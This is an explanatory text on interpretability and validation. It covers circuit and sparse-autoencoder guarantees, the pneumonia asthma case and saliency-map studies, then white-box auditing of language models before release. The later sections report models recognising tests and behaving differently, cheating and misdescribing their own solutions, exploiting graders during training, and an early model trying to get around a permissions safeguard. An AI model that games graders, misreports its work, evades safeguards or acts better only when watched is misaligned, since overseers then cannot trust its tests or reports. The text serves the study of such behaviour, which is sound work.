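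In a circuit for recognising African crocodiles, the method kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped some that respond to birds. Its circuits were up to 80% smaller than ordinary ones and often more accurate. But the method guarantees only that a circuit is stable. If nearly all the crocodile photographs also showed water, a neuron that responds to water could appear in every run, and the method would certify it.

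### How far a sparse autoencoder departs from its model

A sparse autoencoder only approximates the model it describes, which matters if a company consults its features before releasing the model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how much the features change when somebody rewords a sentence. They compared the 20 strongest features before and after the rewording, and measured the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share 10 features have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33.

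| Model | One word replaced by a synonym | All earlier content words replaced | Sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These averages over all layers make the features look less stable than they would be in ordinary use. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activations for the reworded versions and drew a box around them. They searched the box for the point where the features changed most, which may not correspond to any sentence. In their main example, they report that a request about how to culture a sample loses its four biological features when "someone" becomes "somebody". According to the appendix, the features disappeared at a point the search found inside the box, and the paper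 does not show that the reworded sentence itself has this effect.

Stable features are useless if they misrepresent the model's activations. An autoencoder that always showed the same harmless features would have perfect overlap. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to prove an upper bound on how far the autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the model's real activations anywhere in the box. In GPT-2, the bound was below 1 in an early layer but grew in later ones. Attacks also found larger actual differences in later layers, so the increase is not just a result of the proofs overestimating the difference.

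They then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's layer 6 to keep this difference small. The certified limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell from 74.4 to 13.9, which makes the list easier to read. But the typical limit was still about 50, in a box that usually extended no more than 0.7 from its centre in any direction. Only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to stay in the top 20 throughout the box.

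GPT-2 itself may cause some of this. Its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the sentences in which only one word was replaced with a synonym. If a model treats two versions of a sentence differently, a faithful autoencoder should show different features for them. An auditor therefore cannot tell from a change in features alone whether the autoencoder or the model is unreliable.

### The largest models with a guarantee

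Researchers have obtained guarantees for larger models mainly by proving less about them:

| Guarantee | Largest model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over every possible input | One-layer networks for toy tasks | Gross and colleagues, Wu and colleagues |
| A circuit matches the network near chosen inputs | Small image classifiers | Hadad and colleagues |
| Error of a crosscoder's account of one layer | TinyStories-Instruct-33M, with 33 million parameters | *Interactions between crosscoder features* |
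| A circuit stays the same when a few examples change | GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters | Anani and colleagues |
| Error of a sparse autoencoder in one layer, near one sentence | Gemma 2 2B, with 2.6 billion parameters | Ladner and Althoff |

Ladner and Althoff hope to extend their guarantee to a whole language model by linking the layers. For each layer, a verifier would have to prove that all possible outputs fit inside the box of inputs it has checked for the next layer. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the present boxes are about five times too small. Larger boxes make the proofs much weaker. When the researchers made a box of uniform size five times wider, the typical limit on a retrained autoencoder's error rose from 95 to about 18,000.

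## Validation: detecting a system that is right for the wrong reasons

A guarantee of accuracy helps only if the answers counted as correct are the ones people need. A medical project in the mid-1990s ran into this problem. Its researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, neural networks were the most accurate. One measure of accuracy was AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. On one set of patients, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

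Another method was less accurate than the networks but produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger for these patients, but they thought the rule probably described a true pattern in the records. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors explained it this way: asthmatics pay attention to their breathing, so they seek help sooner, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This prompt care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other patients. A model that had learned this pattern might recommend sending asthmatics home, without the treatment that had kept them alive.

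### Why the test score looked good

Researchers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, which are cases from the same collection that they did not use for training. In this project, asthmatics in both the training and held-out data had received the same intensive treatment. Suppose 5% of asthmatics in the records died, compared with 11% of the other patients. A model that predicts a 5% risk for asthmatics will be right about the held-out ones too. If 25% would die without intensive care, researchers could not learn this from the records, because hospitals gave them that care. A larger test set of the same kind would only confirm the 5%. A corrected model would score slightly worse, since it would overestimate the risk to the asthmatics in the records.

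The pattern is also correct for some purposes. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company that wants to know how many patients will survive and need further care, which should take the pattern into account because hospitals will keep treating asthmatics intensively. The model can therefore pass verification, if its specification is to predict the deaths in the records, but fail validation as a way of deciding whom to admit.

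### Reading and editing the pneumonia model

The researchers could have repaired the networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they did not know what else needed repair. Pregnant women may also have received aggressive treatment, and the networks may have learned from this that pregnancy was safe. So the researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

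Their suspicion turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It calculates a risk score as a sum:

score = baseline + *f*<sub>1</sub>(age) + *f*<sub>2</sub>(asthma) + … + *f*<sub>*k*</sub>(age, cancer) + …

Each *f* is a graph that a doctor can look at, and ten of the 56 combine two facts. The probability of death is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−score</sup>). A score of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, close to the average, and one more point raises it to 23%.

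The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Caruana believes the networks of the 1990s had learned such patterns too, but nobody noticed because the rule-learning program had not produced rules about them.

A doctor can correct the model by removing the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data before training would not solve the problem, because the model could pick up the same pattern through related facts, such as wheezing, where people would be less likely to notice it. Weld and Bansal instead suggest adding a missing fact, such as whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist. After retraining, the model might attribute the benefit to the specialist rather than to asthma.

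*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) presents a tool for making such edits by hand and demonstrates it on pneumonia risk by removing the effect of asthma and smoothing out a sudden jump in risk between ages 86 and 87. The paper calls the asthma edit conservative because one could argue that asthma should raise the risk. The records can't show how much it should raise it, so someone has to make a medical judgment.

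The readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and Caruana considers it as accurate as the best networks from the original project. But the same method produced 4,456 terms for a second task, predicting which patients would soon return to hospital. Caruana and colleagues examined only the six most important terms for each of three patients.

The pneumonia case is weaker evidence for readable models than it seems. The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rule-learning program had. They could have checked this by changing "asthma" from no to yes in the patients' records and comparing the networks' predictions, then done the same for each of the other 45 facts. A doctor reviewing the 46 results would probably have been as surprised by asthma as a doctor looking at the graphs. This kind of check is much harder for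 an image, because a single pixel has no medical meaning.

### Shortcuts and maps of influential inputs

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails in use, like the snow behind the wolves or the opponent's paddle in Pong. Researchers call reliance on such features shortcut learning. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) mentions a hip fracture detection network that relied on the type of scanner. If doctors at one hospital send the more serious cases to a particular machine, scanner type could be a useful clue there but useless at another hospital.

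Test scores often miss shortcuts for the same reason they missed the asthma problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same misleading correlations as training data, so accuracy stays high while developers are choosing between models. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) says this is why developers turn to explanations.

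For images, the usual explanation is a map that highlights influential pixels. The simplest method calculates, for each pixel, how much the network's score for its answer would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score for "wolf" by 0.05, the pixel gets the value 5, and pixels with large values appear bright on the map. A variant called SmoothGrad adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their maps. If the map for a photo of a wolf is brightest over the snow, a developer has reason to suspect a shortcut.

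The map helps only if it is faithful to the network, the developer reads it correctly, and it reveals something the developer could not have found as easily by running more tests.

### Maps that highlight what the network ignores

An explanation of a network is hard to judge when nobody knows what the network actually relies on. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) therefore planted faults in networks and checked whether methods that highlight parts of an image revealed them. They trained one network on birds that always appeared in front of the sky and dogs that always appeared in front of a bamboo forest. It learned to use the background as a shortcut, and sorted pictures of sky and bamboo alone with 97% accuracy. The 15 methods they tested generally highlighted the background, as they should.

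The maps were less useful for other faults. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the training images, those images produced nearly the same maps as they did with the right labels. The researchers also replaced the weights in a trained network's upper layers with random numbers, which destroyed much of what it had learned, but some methods still produced almost the same maps. Such maps cannot be faithful, because they do not depend on a large part of the computation behind the answer.

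The 2022 study found that maps can also raise false alarms. In one task, a network had to estimate the age group of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto all the training X-rays from one age group, so that the network could recognise the group by the tag. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They also trained networks that did not rely on the tag and gave them tagged images.

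The table shows how closely the maps from the simplest method resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Identical images score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0.

| Task | Network that relied on the tag | Healthy network |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The method highlighted the tag in both kinds of network, and for dogs it highlighted the tag slightly more in the healthy networks. A developer seeing such a map could spend weeks trying to repair a fault that does not exist. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks and image lightness, likewise concludes that explanations depend on how conspicuous a feature is, not on how informative it is for the task.

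Highlighting can also miss a real shortcut. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the background instead of adding a tag, none of the methods reliably showed that a network was using the blur. A map can only highlight what is in the image, so a developer who happens to examine only X-rays without tags will not see a tag highlighted.

### What testers and data scientists noticed

A faithful map is useful only if people act on it. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells programs that recognise dog breeds. They saw photographs, the network's answers and the highlighted maps, and rated whether they would recommend selling the program, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

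The median rating was 3 or 4 for a healthy network, depending on the highlighting method, and 2 or 3 for one that relied on the background. Most testers noticed that the second network's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. They gave a network trained on wrong labels median ratings of only 1 or 2, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. A network that relies on a shortcut, such as the background, may give no wrong answers during testing, so testers who judge it by its answers are likely to approve it.

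In the 2022 study, 200 people did a similar task, and about half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts and not others. Besides highlighting, they tried two other kinds of explanation. Concept scores measure how much an answer depends on a concept that somebody has chosen in advance, such as a tag. Influential examples are the training images that affected an answer most. A control group saw only the network's answers. The median ratings were:

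| Explanation | Healthy network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Healthy network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for people who had not been warned, and that only concept scores were effective for people who had. This is a little harsh, because unwarned people who saw highlighting or concept scores rated the faulty network one point lower than the healthy one, while the control group rated both the same. But they still gave the faulty network a 3, which is neutral, and a company is unlikely to cancel a release over a neutral rating.

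Many of these testers were not professionals. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, along with charts explaining it. Six had a readable model of the same general type as the pneumonia model. The other five used SHAP, a popular tool that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

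The researchers had prepared six problems and asked a question about each. They counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as finding the problem. The 11 participants found about two and a half problems each on average. They did best on two that a careful person could notice without the charts. Ten realised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not suit the present, and eight that 20 wrong predictions were too few to show how to improve the model. The other four problems were in the data, such as three names for the same type of employer. Together, the participants had 44 chances to find one of these four and did so 11 times.

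Researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners in a dataset with 38, so the charts showed a sudden peak in income at that age. Four participants were suspicious. Another wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. They showed some of them charts with the input names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to release it as those who saw the real charts. Overall, about two thirds favoured releasing it. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the scores in any of the charts measured. People with more experience of machine learning were less willing to release the model.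 Those who used the readable model understood their charts better than those who used SHAP.

The study shows that data scientists can look at a chart of a fault and explain the fault away. Neither part of the study had a group that worked without explanations, so it cannot establish whether the charts made anyone worse at finding faults.

### A visible formula that made errors harder to notice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) had a comparison group, but its 3,800 participants were ordinary people, not developers. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups. In the simplest version, the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

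People who saw this simple formula were better at predicting what the model would do. Everyone then saw an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, which is far too much. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not.

The result held in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, in which participants wrote down their own estimates of all the prices before they saw the model. In a fourth experiment, the researchers pointed out the strange number of bathrooms to some participants, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference for them. The researchers suspect that the formula had distracted people from the apartment. As a simple precaution, a developer could write down what the model ought to do before looking at an explanation of what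 it does.

The formula hindered people who were using the model to make a decision, but it was very useful to the researchers themselves, who were looking for the model's weaknesses. They knew from the large figure for bathrooms that the model would overprice an apartment with too many of them, and they chose their test cases accordingly. Choosing test cases is much closer to a programmer's job than estimating a price is.

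### Explanations compared with more tests

In the 2022 study, highlighting worked best for a visible shortcut that the tester already suspected. But once a tester suspects a particular shortcut, testing for it directly is better than looking at a map. To test for the tag, they can paste it onto other X-rays and count how often the network's answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to classify their networks. They called a network faulty if adding the tag switched the answer to the age group linked with it more than 85% of the time, and healthy if this happened less than 10% of the time. The test also works for a blurred background, which the maps could not reliably reveal.

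An explanation is more valuable if it suggests a shortcut that nobody had thought of, as the asthma rule and the Pong tree did. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers*, try to achieve this for networks that recognise sounds. Their method works as follows:

1. It picks out the parts of each recording that explain the network's answer.
2. Several AI models describe these parts in words.
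3. A language model looks through the descriptions for concepts that keep recurring.
4. A person reads the list of concepts and decides which ones look like shortcuts.

Bolaños and colleagues tested the method on collections of recordings with and without misleading correlations. It reliably found the shortcuts the networks had learned, such as recognising applause by the laughter that came with it. It improves on the methods in the 2022 study because nobody has to name the shortcut beforehand and people read a list of words instead of judging one map at a time. The developer can then add laughter to recordings without applause to check whether the network mistakes laughter for applause. *UNMASK* (2026) combines both steps for networks that classify text, finding a shortcut and verifying that it causes the answers.

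However, the researchers chose which correlations their recordings contained, so the experiment does not show how many unplanned shortcuts a developer would find this way. It also does not show whether testing the network on recordings from elsewhere would be quicker. A sharp fall in accuracy on new recordings would also reveal that something was wrong, but would not identify the problem.

Few studies make such comparisons. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it improves and compare it with simpler methods. It cites a benchmark in which prompting and further training often worked better than interpretability methods for changing a language model's behaviour. For images, Adebayo and colleagues mention a large study in which highlighting helped people no more than showing them similar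 training images.

Orgad and colleagues also describe robotics researchers who estimated how much each training demonstration helped or harmed a robot's performance and removed the harmful ones. The robot achieved the best results so far with only 33% of the original data. Ranking training examples has also helped researchers find wrong labels, a fault that highlighted maps did not reveal in the 2020 study. Developers may therefore need to choose an explanation method to suit the fault they are looking for.

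In the pneumonia project, more testing could have shown the researchers that a network predicted a lower risk for asthmatics. But to recognise this as a fault, they needed doctors who knew how hospitals treated these patients. The researchers could not ethically have measured how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatics without intensive care, because a hospital would have had to withhold that care from some of them.

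## Examining language models from the inside before release

The pneumonia networks gave a patient's record the same score whether it came from a test set or a hospital ward, but developers cannot assume that a language model will behave the same way in tests as in use. Test conversations often contain invented companies, simulated tools or tidy moral dilemmas, and a model that recognises from these signs that it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless, but developers cannot tell from good test behaviour alone whether it does.

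Evaluation awareness also undermines the statistical case for reliability, which assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will be used in. If the model can tell when it is being tested and acts differently, more tests of the same kind will not show how reliable it is in real use.

### Models that notice tests without mentioning it

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, checked how well the model recognised when it was being tested. The results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In a system card, a company describes a new model's abilities and safety tests.

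| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested during a test | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 was the best of the three models at spotting tests when the institute asked it directly, but it mentioned them least often in the test conversations. Someone who read only those conversations would have concluded that it noticed tests least often. Its answers to the institute don't prove that it recognises tests when nobody asks, or that it changes its behaviour when it does.

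Another outside tester, Apollo Research, ended its assessment without reaching a judgement on the model. It found no serious misbehaviour in two early versions, but the model reasoned so often about being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Anthropic published a joint statement with Apollo that the testing was not evidence for or against the model's good behaviour.

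There is some evidence that a later model does change its behaviour when told that it is being measured. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 for all users and Claude Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Two days after the release, the blogger peralice reported giving Fable 5.2 a task that tempts it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task measured its behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

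The experiment took a couple of days and used only one task, so peralice calls the results very tentative. The experiment also shows how easily a tester can be fooled. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most of peralice's other tasks that the few runs marked as cheating looked like mistakes by the automatic grader. A closer reading showed that the grader was right and that the model had described its own solution falsely.

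### Reading activations as well as text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read this text for signs of trouble. It is convenient evidence, but it can leave things out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, reports a case in which the model had to describe an image that nobody had attached, and it made up a description. Its reasoning never mentioned that the image was missing, although a feature for missing attachments was active inside the model while it wrote.

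Reasoning text could also contain information that people cannot see, for example in the choice of words or punctuation. To check this for Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model paraphrase 11,000 pieces of reasoning about mathematics, which should destroy most hidden information. It then trained two copies of the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, one on the originals and the other on the paraphrases. Both copies did about equally well on a mathematics contest, so most of the useful information was probably in the plain meaning of the text. The experiment covers only mathematics and does not show whether the text leaves out anything important.

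White-box analysis offers a second source of evidence. Anthropic's investigators used four main tools:

- Sparse autoencoder features let a program search the activations for concepts such as deception, distress or being tested.
- An attribution graph traces how features influence one another on the way to a particular output. It uses a crosscoder in place of parts of the real model, so it is approximate.
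- An activation oracle is a copy of the model that engineers have trained to take in the original's activations at one word and describe their meaning in ordinary language.
- Steering adds or subtracts a chosen pattern of activity while the model is running, to see how its behaviour changes.

A simple example from the Anthropic card shows the oracle's strengths and weaknesses. The model reads the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and has to continue the rhyme. The oracle uses the activations at the end of the line, before the model has written anything, and describes a children's verse that is probably about a rabbit. But it misquotes the line in two different ways and guesses that the text comes from a casual web page. An investigator can trust the gist of such a description more than its details.

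### The auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a bad objective that had been deliberately trained into a model. The researchers first taught the model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also began to exploit others that it had only read about. Its objective had become to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not this helped the user.

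Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send it messages and read the replies, did not. Successful methods included examining sparse autoencoder features, searching the training data, and using prompts that got the model to reveal more than it normally would.

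The game shows the value of greater access, but not how much of that value comes from looking inside the model. The three winning teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the errors outright. A company auditing its own model would have the training data too, but if the model had picked up a bad objective by accident, there might be no document explaining it.

*AuditBench* (2026) compares the methods more systematically. The researchers trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools. Internal methods sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used another model to write many varied prompts for the model being investigated. Some tools produced useful clues on their own but did not help the agent, apparently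 because it did not use the clues well.

This result suggests that internal evidence is not necessarily better than questioning a model. However, the models in *AuditBench* concealed a behaviour they had been taught and did not have to recognise a test first, so the result may not hold for a model that behaves well only when it notices that it is being tested.

### Finding the cause of strange behaviour

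Internal methods have been most clearly useful for explaining strange behaviour that investigators had already noticed. In one test of Opus 4.6, a software tool returned a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, 492, but the model told the user that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features linked to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was trying to deceive the user.

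The attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result outweighed the tool's answer. After the model wrote 491, however, the deception features became active, and the oracle described the answer as deceptive. Anthropic concludes that the model did not set out to deceive but afterwards internally represented its answer as misleading. This conclusion may still be too strong, since a feature that is active after a false statement might only indicate that the statement is false.

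Programmers need to know which explanation is correct because each requires a different fix. If the model confuses its own calculations with a tool's output, they could train it on examples in which the two disagree. That training might teach the model very little about honesty if it misreports results on purpose.

In another case during training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but wrote 48 instead, wrote that it kept "writing 48 by accident", and finally answered 48. Anthropic traced the number to a feature for saying 48 that was active as soon as the model read the problem. The oracle described the problem as a classic with the standard answer 48. The answer key used in training wrongly gave 48, so the model had been rewarded for that answer and had apparently memorised it.

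This explanation identifies a cause that programmers can remove, like the barrier beside the warehouse robot's route. They can correct the wrong answer in the key and look for others. They could also have checked the key without examining the model's internals, because the model's complaints showed which answer it treated as correct. The internal evidence mainly ruled out other explanations, such as a fault in the model's arithmetic.

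An earlier version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. It replied in Russian to somebody who was drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept next door. A feature for Russia had become active at the word "next", long before the reply. In four other conversations, which ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the oracle also detected the language well before the model used it. Developers who knew this could look for training examples that had taught the model to guess a user's native language, rather than for a fault in how it writes replies.

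### Suppressing the signs of test recognition

Investigators can also use internal methods to ask how a model would behave if it did not think it was being tested. Anthropic did this for Opus 4.6 in three steps:

1. Researchers gave the model two nearly identical sentences, one describing an AI undergoing a test and the other an AI having a conversation. They recorded the activations for each and subtracted one set from the other. The difference, *v*, represents the idea of being tested.
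2. They scaled *v* to the average size of the activations in the middle of the model. During a test, they replaced the activations *h* at each layer with *h* − 0.1*v*.
3. They repeated the test with differences that have nothing to do with testing, such as the one between a train arriving and a train leaving. If these changed the model's behaviour as much, the cause would be the interference itself and not the idea of being tested.

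The researchers tried four versions of *v*, each made from different sentences. One moderately increased bad behaviour, mainly by making the model more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from the company deploying it. The other three had much smaller effects. In tests that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, bad behaviour stayed close to zero throughout.

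Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than its test results suggest. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, because an outrageous request looks like both a test and a crime. In that case, a real criminal's request would raise the same suspicion, and removing that suspicion would make the model less careful than it is in real use.

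The suppression was also incomplete. In the blackmail test, the model almost stopped mentioning that it was being tested, but in many conversations the oracle still detected signs that the model recognized the test. The low rate of blackmail therefore does not show what the model would do if it believed the situation was real.

The figures for unspoken recognition depend heavily on the oracle's accuracy. Anthropic applied the oracle to 50 words or word fragments in each conversation and counted the conversation if at least one description mentioned a test. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test in 2% of descriptions, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 would be 1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 64%. A fall in the rate after suppression is better evidence than the rate itself, because false alarms should affect the measurements both before and after suppression.

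Similar experiments on Opus 4.8 were harder to interpret. All three versions of *v* that Anthropic tried increased bad behaviour, including deception and important omissions, across 200 test scenarios. But the unrelated differences also increased it, though by less, and the interference made the model's writing measurably worse. The model often noticed a problem while reasoning but left it out of its answer. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model is more forthcoming when it suspects a test, but the disruption could also have made it lose track of what it had just worked out.

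Making tests more realistic avoids this problem, and internal methods can measure the realism. Anthropic measured how strongly the idea of being tested was present in the model during simulated coding sessions based on real ones, and during real sessions by its own employees. If the model did not distinguish between the two, about half of the simulated sessions would score at or below the median real session. The actual share was about 30%. In other kinds of tests, the idea of being tested was much stronger. This measure gives developers a target for designing tests without interfering with the model.

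### Thinking about the grader

Anthropic's greatest concern about Opus 4.8 was that it had begun to speculate about how its answers would be graded. In about 0.1% of training episodes, its reasoning included ways to satisfy a grader that departed from the purpose of the task, such as choosing an answer based on what a hidden test would probably check. A model that learns to do this may prioritize appearing to succeed over completing the task.

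Anthropic also looked for this tendency where the model's text did not mention it. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and translated the model's activations at 50 points in each episode into short descriptions. A second model then classified whether each description was about a grader. In around 5% of episodes, this check found signs of a grader that neither the instructions nor the model's text had mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

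Anthropic thinks the true rate could be higher than 5%, because the method samples so few points. It could also be much lower, because with 50 points per episode, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would be enough to flag 5% of the episodes. Anthropic has some evidence from other experiments that the descriptions are not simply made up, but it calls the findings preliminary and is not fully confident in the model that judged them.

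The company released Opus 4.8 anyway. The tendency had not led to more bad behaviour in its tests, and the model did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most measures of alignment, including honesty about its own work, but it was somewhat easier to manipulate with instructions hidden in the material it was working on. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of this assessment with the staff's internal discussions. The review found that no test looked specifically for behaviour adapted to the training process. The behavioural tests therefore could not answer the question raised by the internal evidence, and Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of such behaviour.

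White-box analysis can also affect a model long before release. While training Opus 4.8, Anthropic monitored features for cheating, deception and similar concepts. It flagged episodes in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set, had a Claude model group and filter them, and had people review the worst. Engineers sometimes corrected training problems they found this way, but they never used the features to calculate rewards. A model that lost reward whenever a deception feature was active might learn to deceive without activating it, and developers could then no longer use that feature to detect deception.

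### What decided the releases

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes the company's most cautious release of the year. Early results suggested a large jump in ability, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its own staff use a model widely. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage internal systems. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February.

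In one of the rare episodes of bad behaviour that appeared afterwards, a safeguard stopped an early version of the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model described the block as appropriate, then tried to get around it. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes, even when the text left it unclear whether the model was aware of breaking a rule. This is useful evidence of whether a model knowingly broke a rule or misunderstood it and needs a clearer one.

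Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers, not because of these findings.

| Model | Main finding from inside the model | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Suppressing signs of test recognition made it moderately more willing to help with misuse | To all users |
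| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Features for concealment were active when early versions broke rules | To selected partners, because of its hacking ability |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Possible unspoken reasoning about graders in about 5% of training episodes | To all users |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Test recognition appeared to shape a choice in 43% of test conversations | Fable to all users, Mythos to approved organisations |

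The card for Opus 4.6 states that none of the bad behaviour Anthropic found was serious enough to affect its decision to release the model. White-box work also plays a minor part in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month. The report argues that the model could not have undermined the company's safety tests, and it cites "exploratory interpretability investigations" as one of seven kinds of evidence. The others include the model's limited reliability on complex tasks and tests of its ability to carry out sabotage.

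Behaviour has since affected Anthropic's judgment more visibly than internal evidence has. The June card for Claude Mythos 5 reports internal evidence that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them, yet Anthropic rated its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic had discussed this change in its August risk report and attributes it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

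The figure of 43% for the newest model comes from an automated procedure. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examines each test conversation, and a second model gives a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links the tested model's recognition that it is in a test to a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

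These figures do not show whether the choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. This is the main complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which finds little or no estimate in the card of how recognition changes the model's behaviour. A model that refuses to help a criminal because the request might be a test counts towards the 43%, and so does one that would have cheated if it had not suspected a test. Only the second should worry a company about to release the model. Suppressing the recognition, as in the earlier cards, is one way to distinguish the two cases, despite its problems.

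### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

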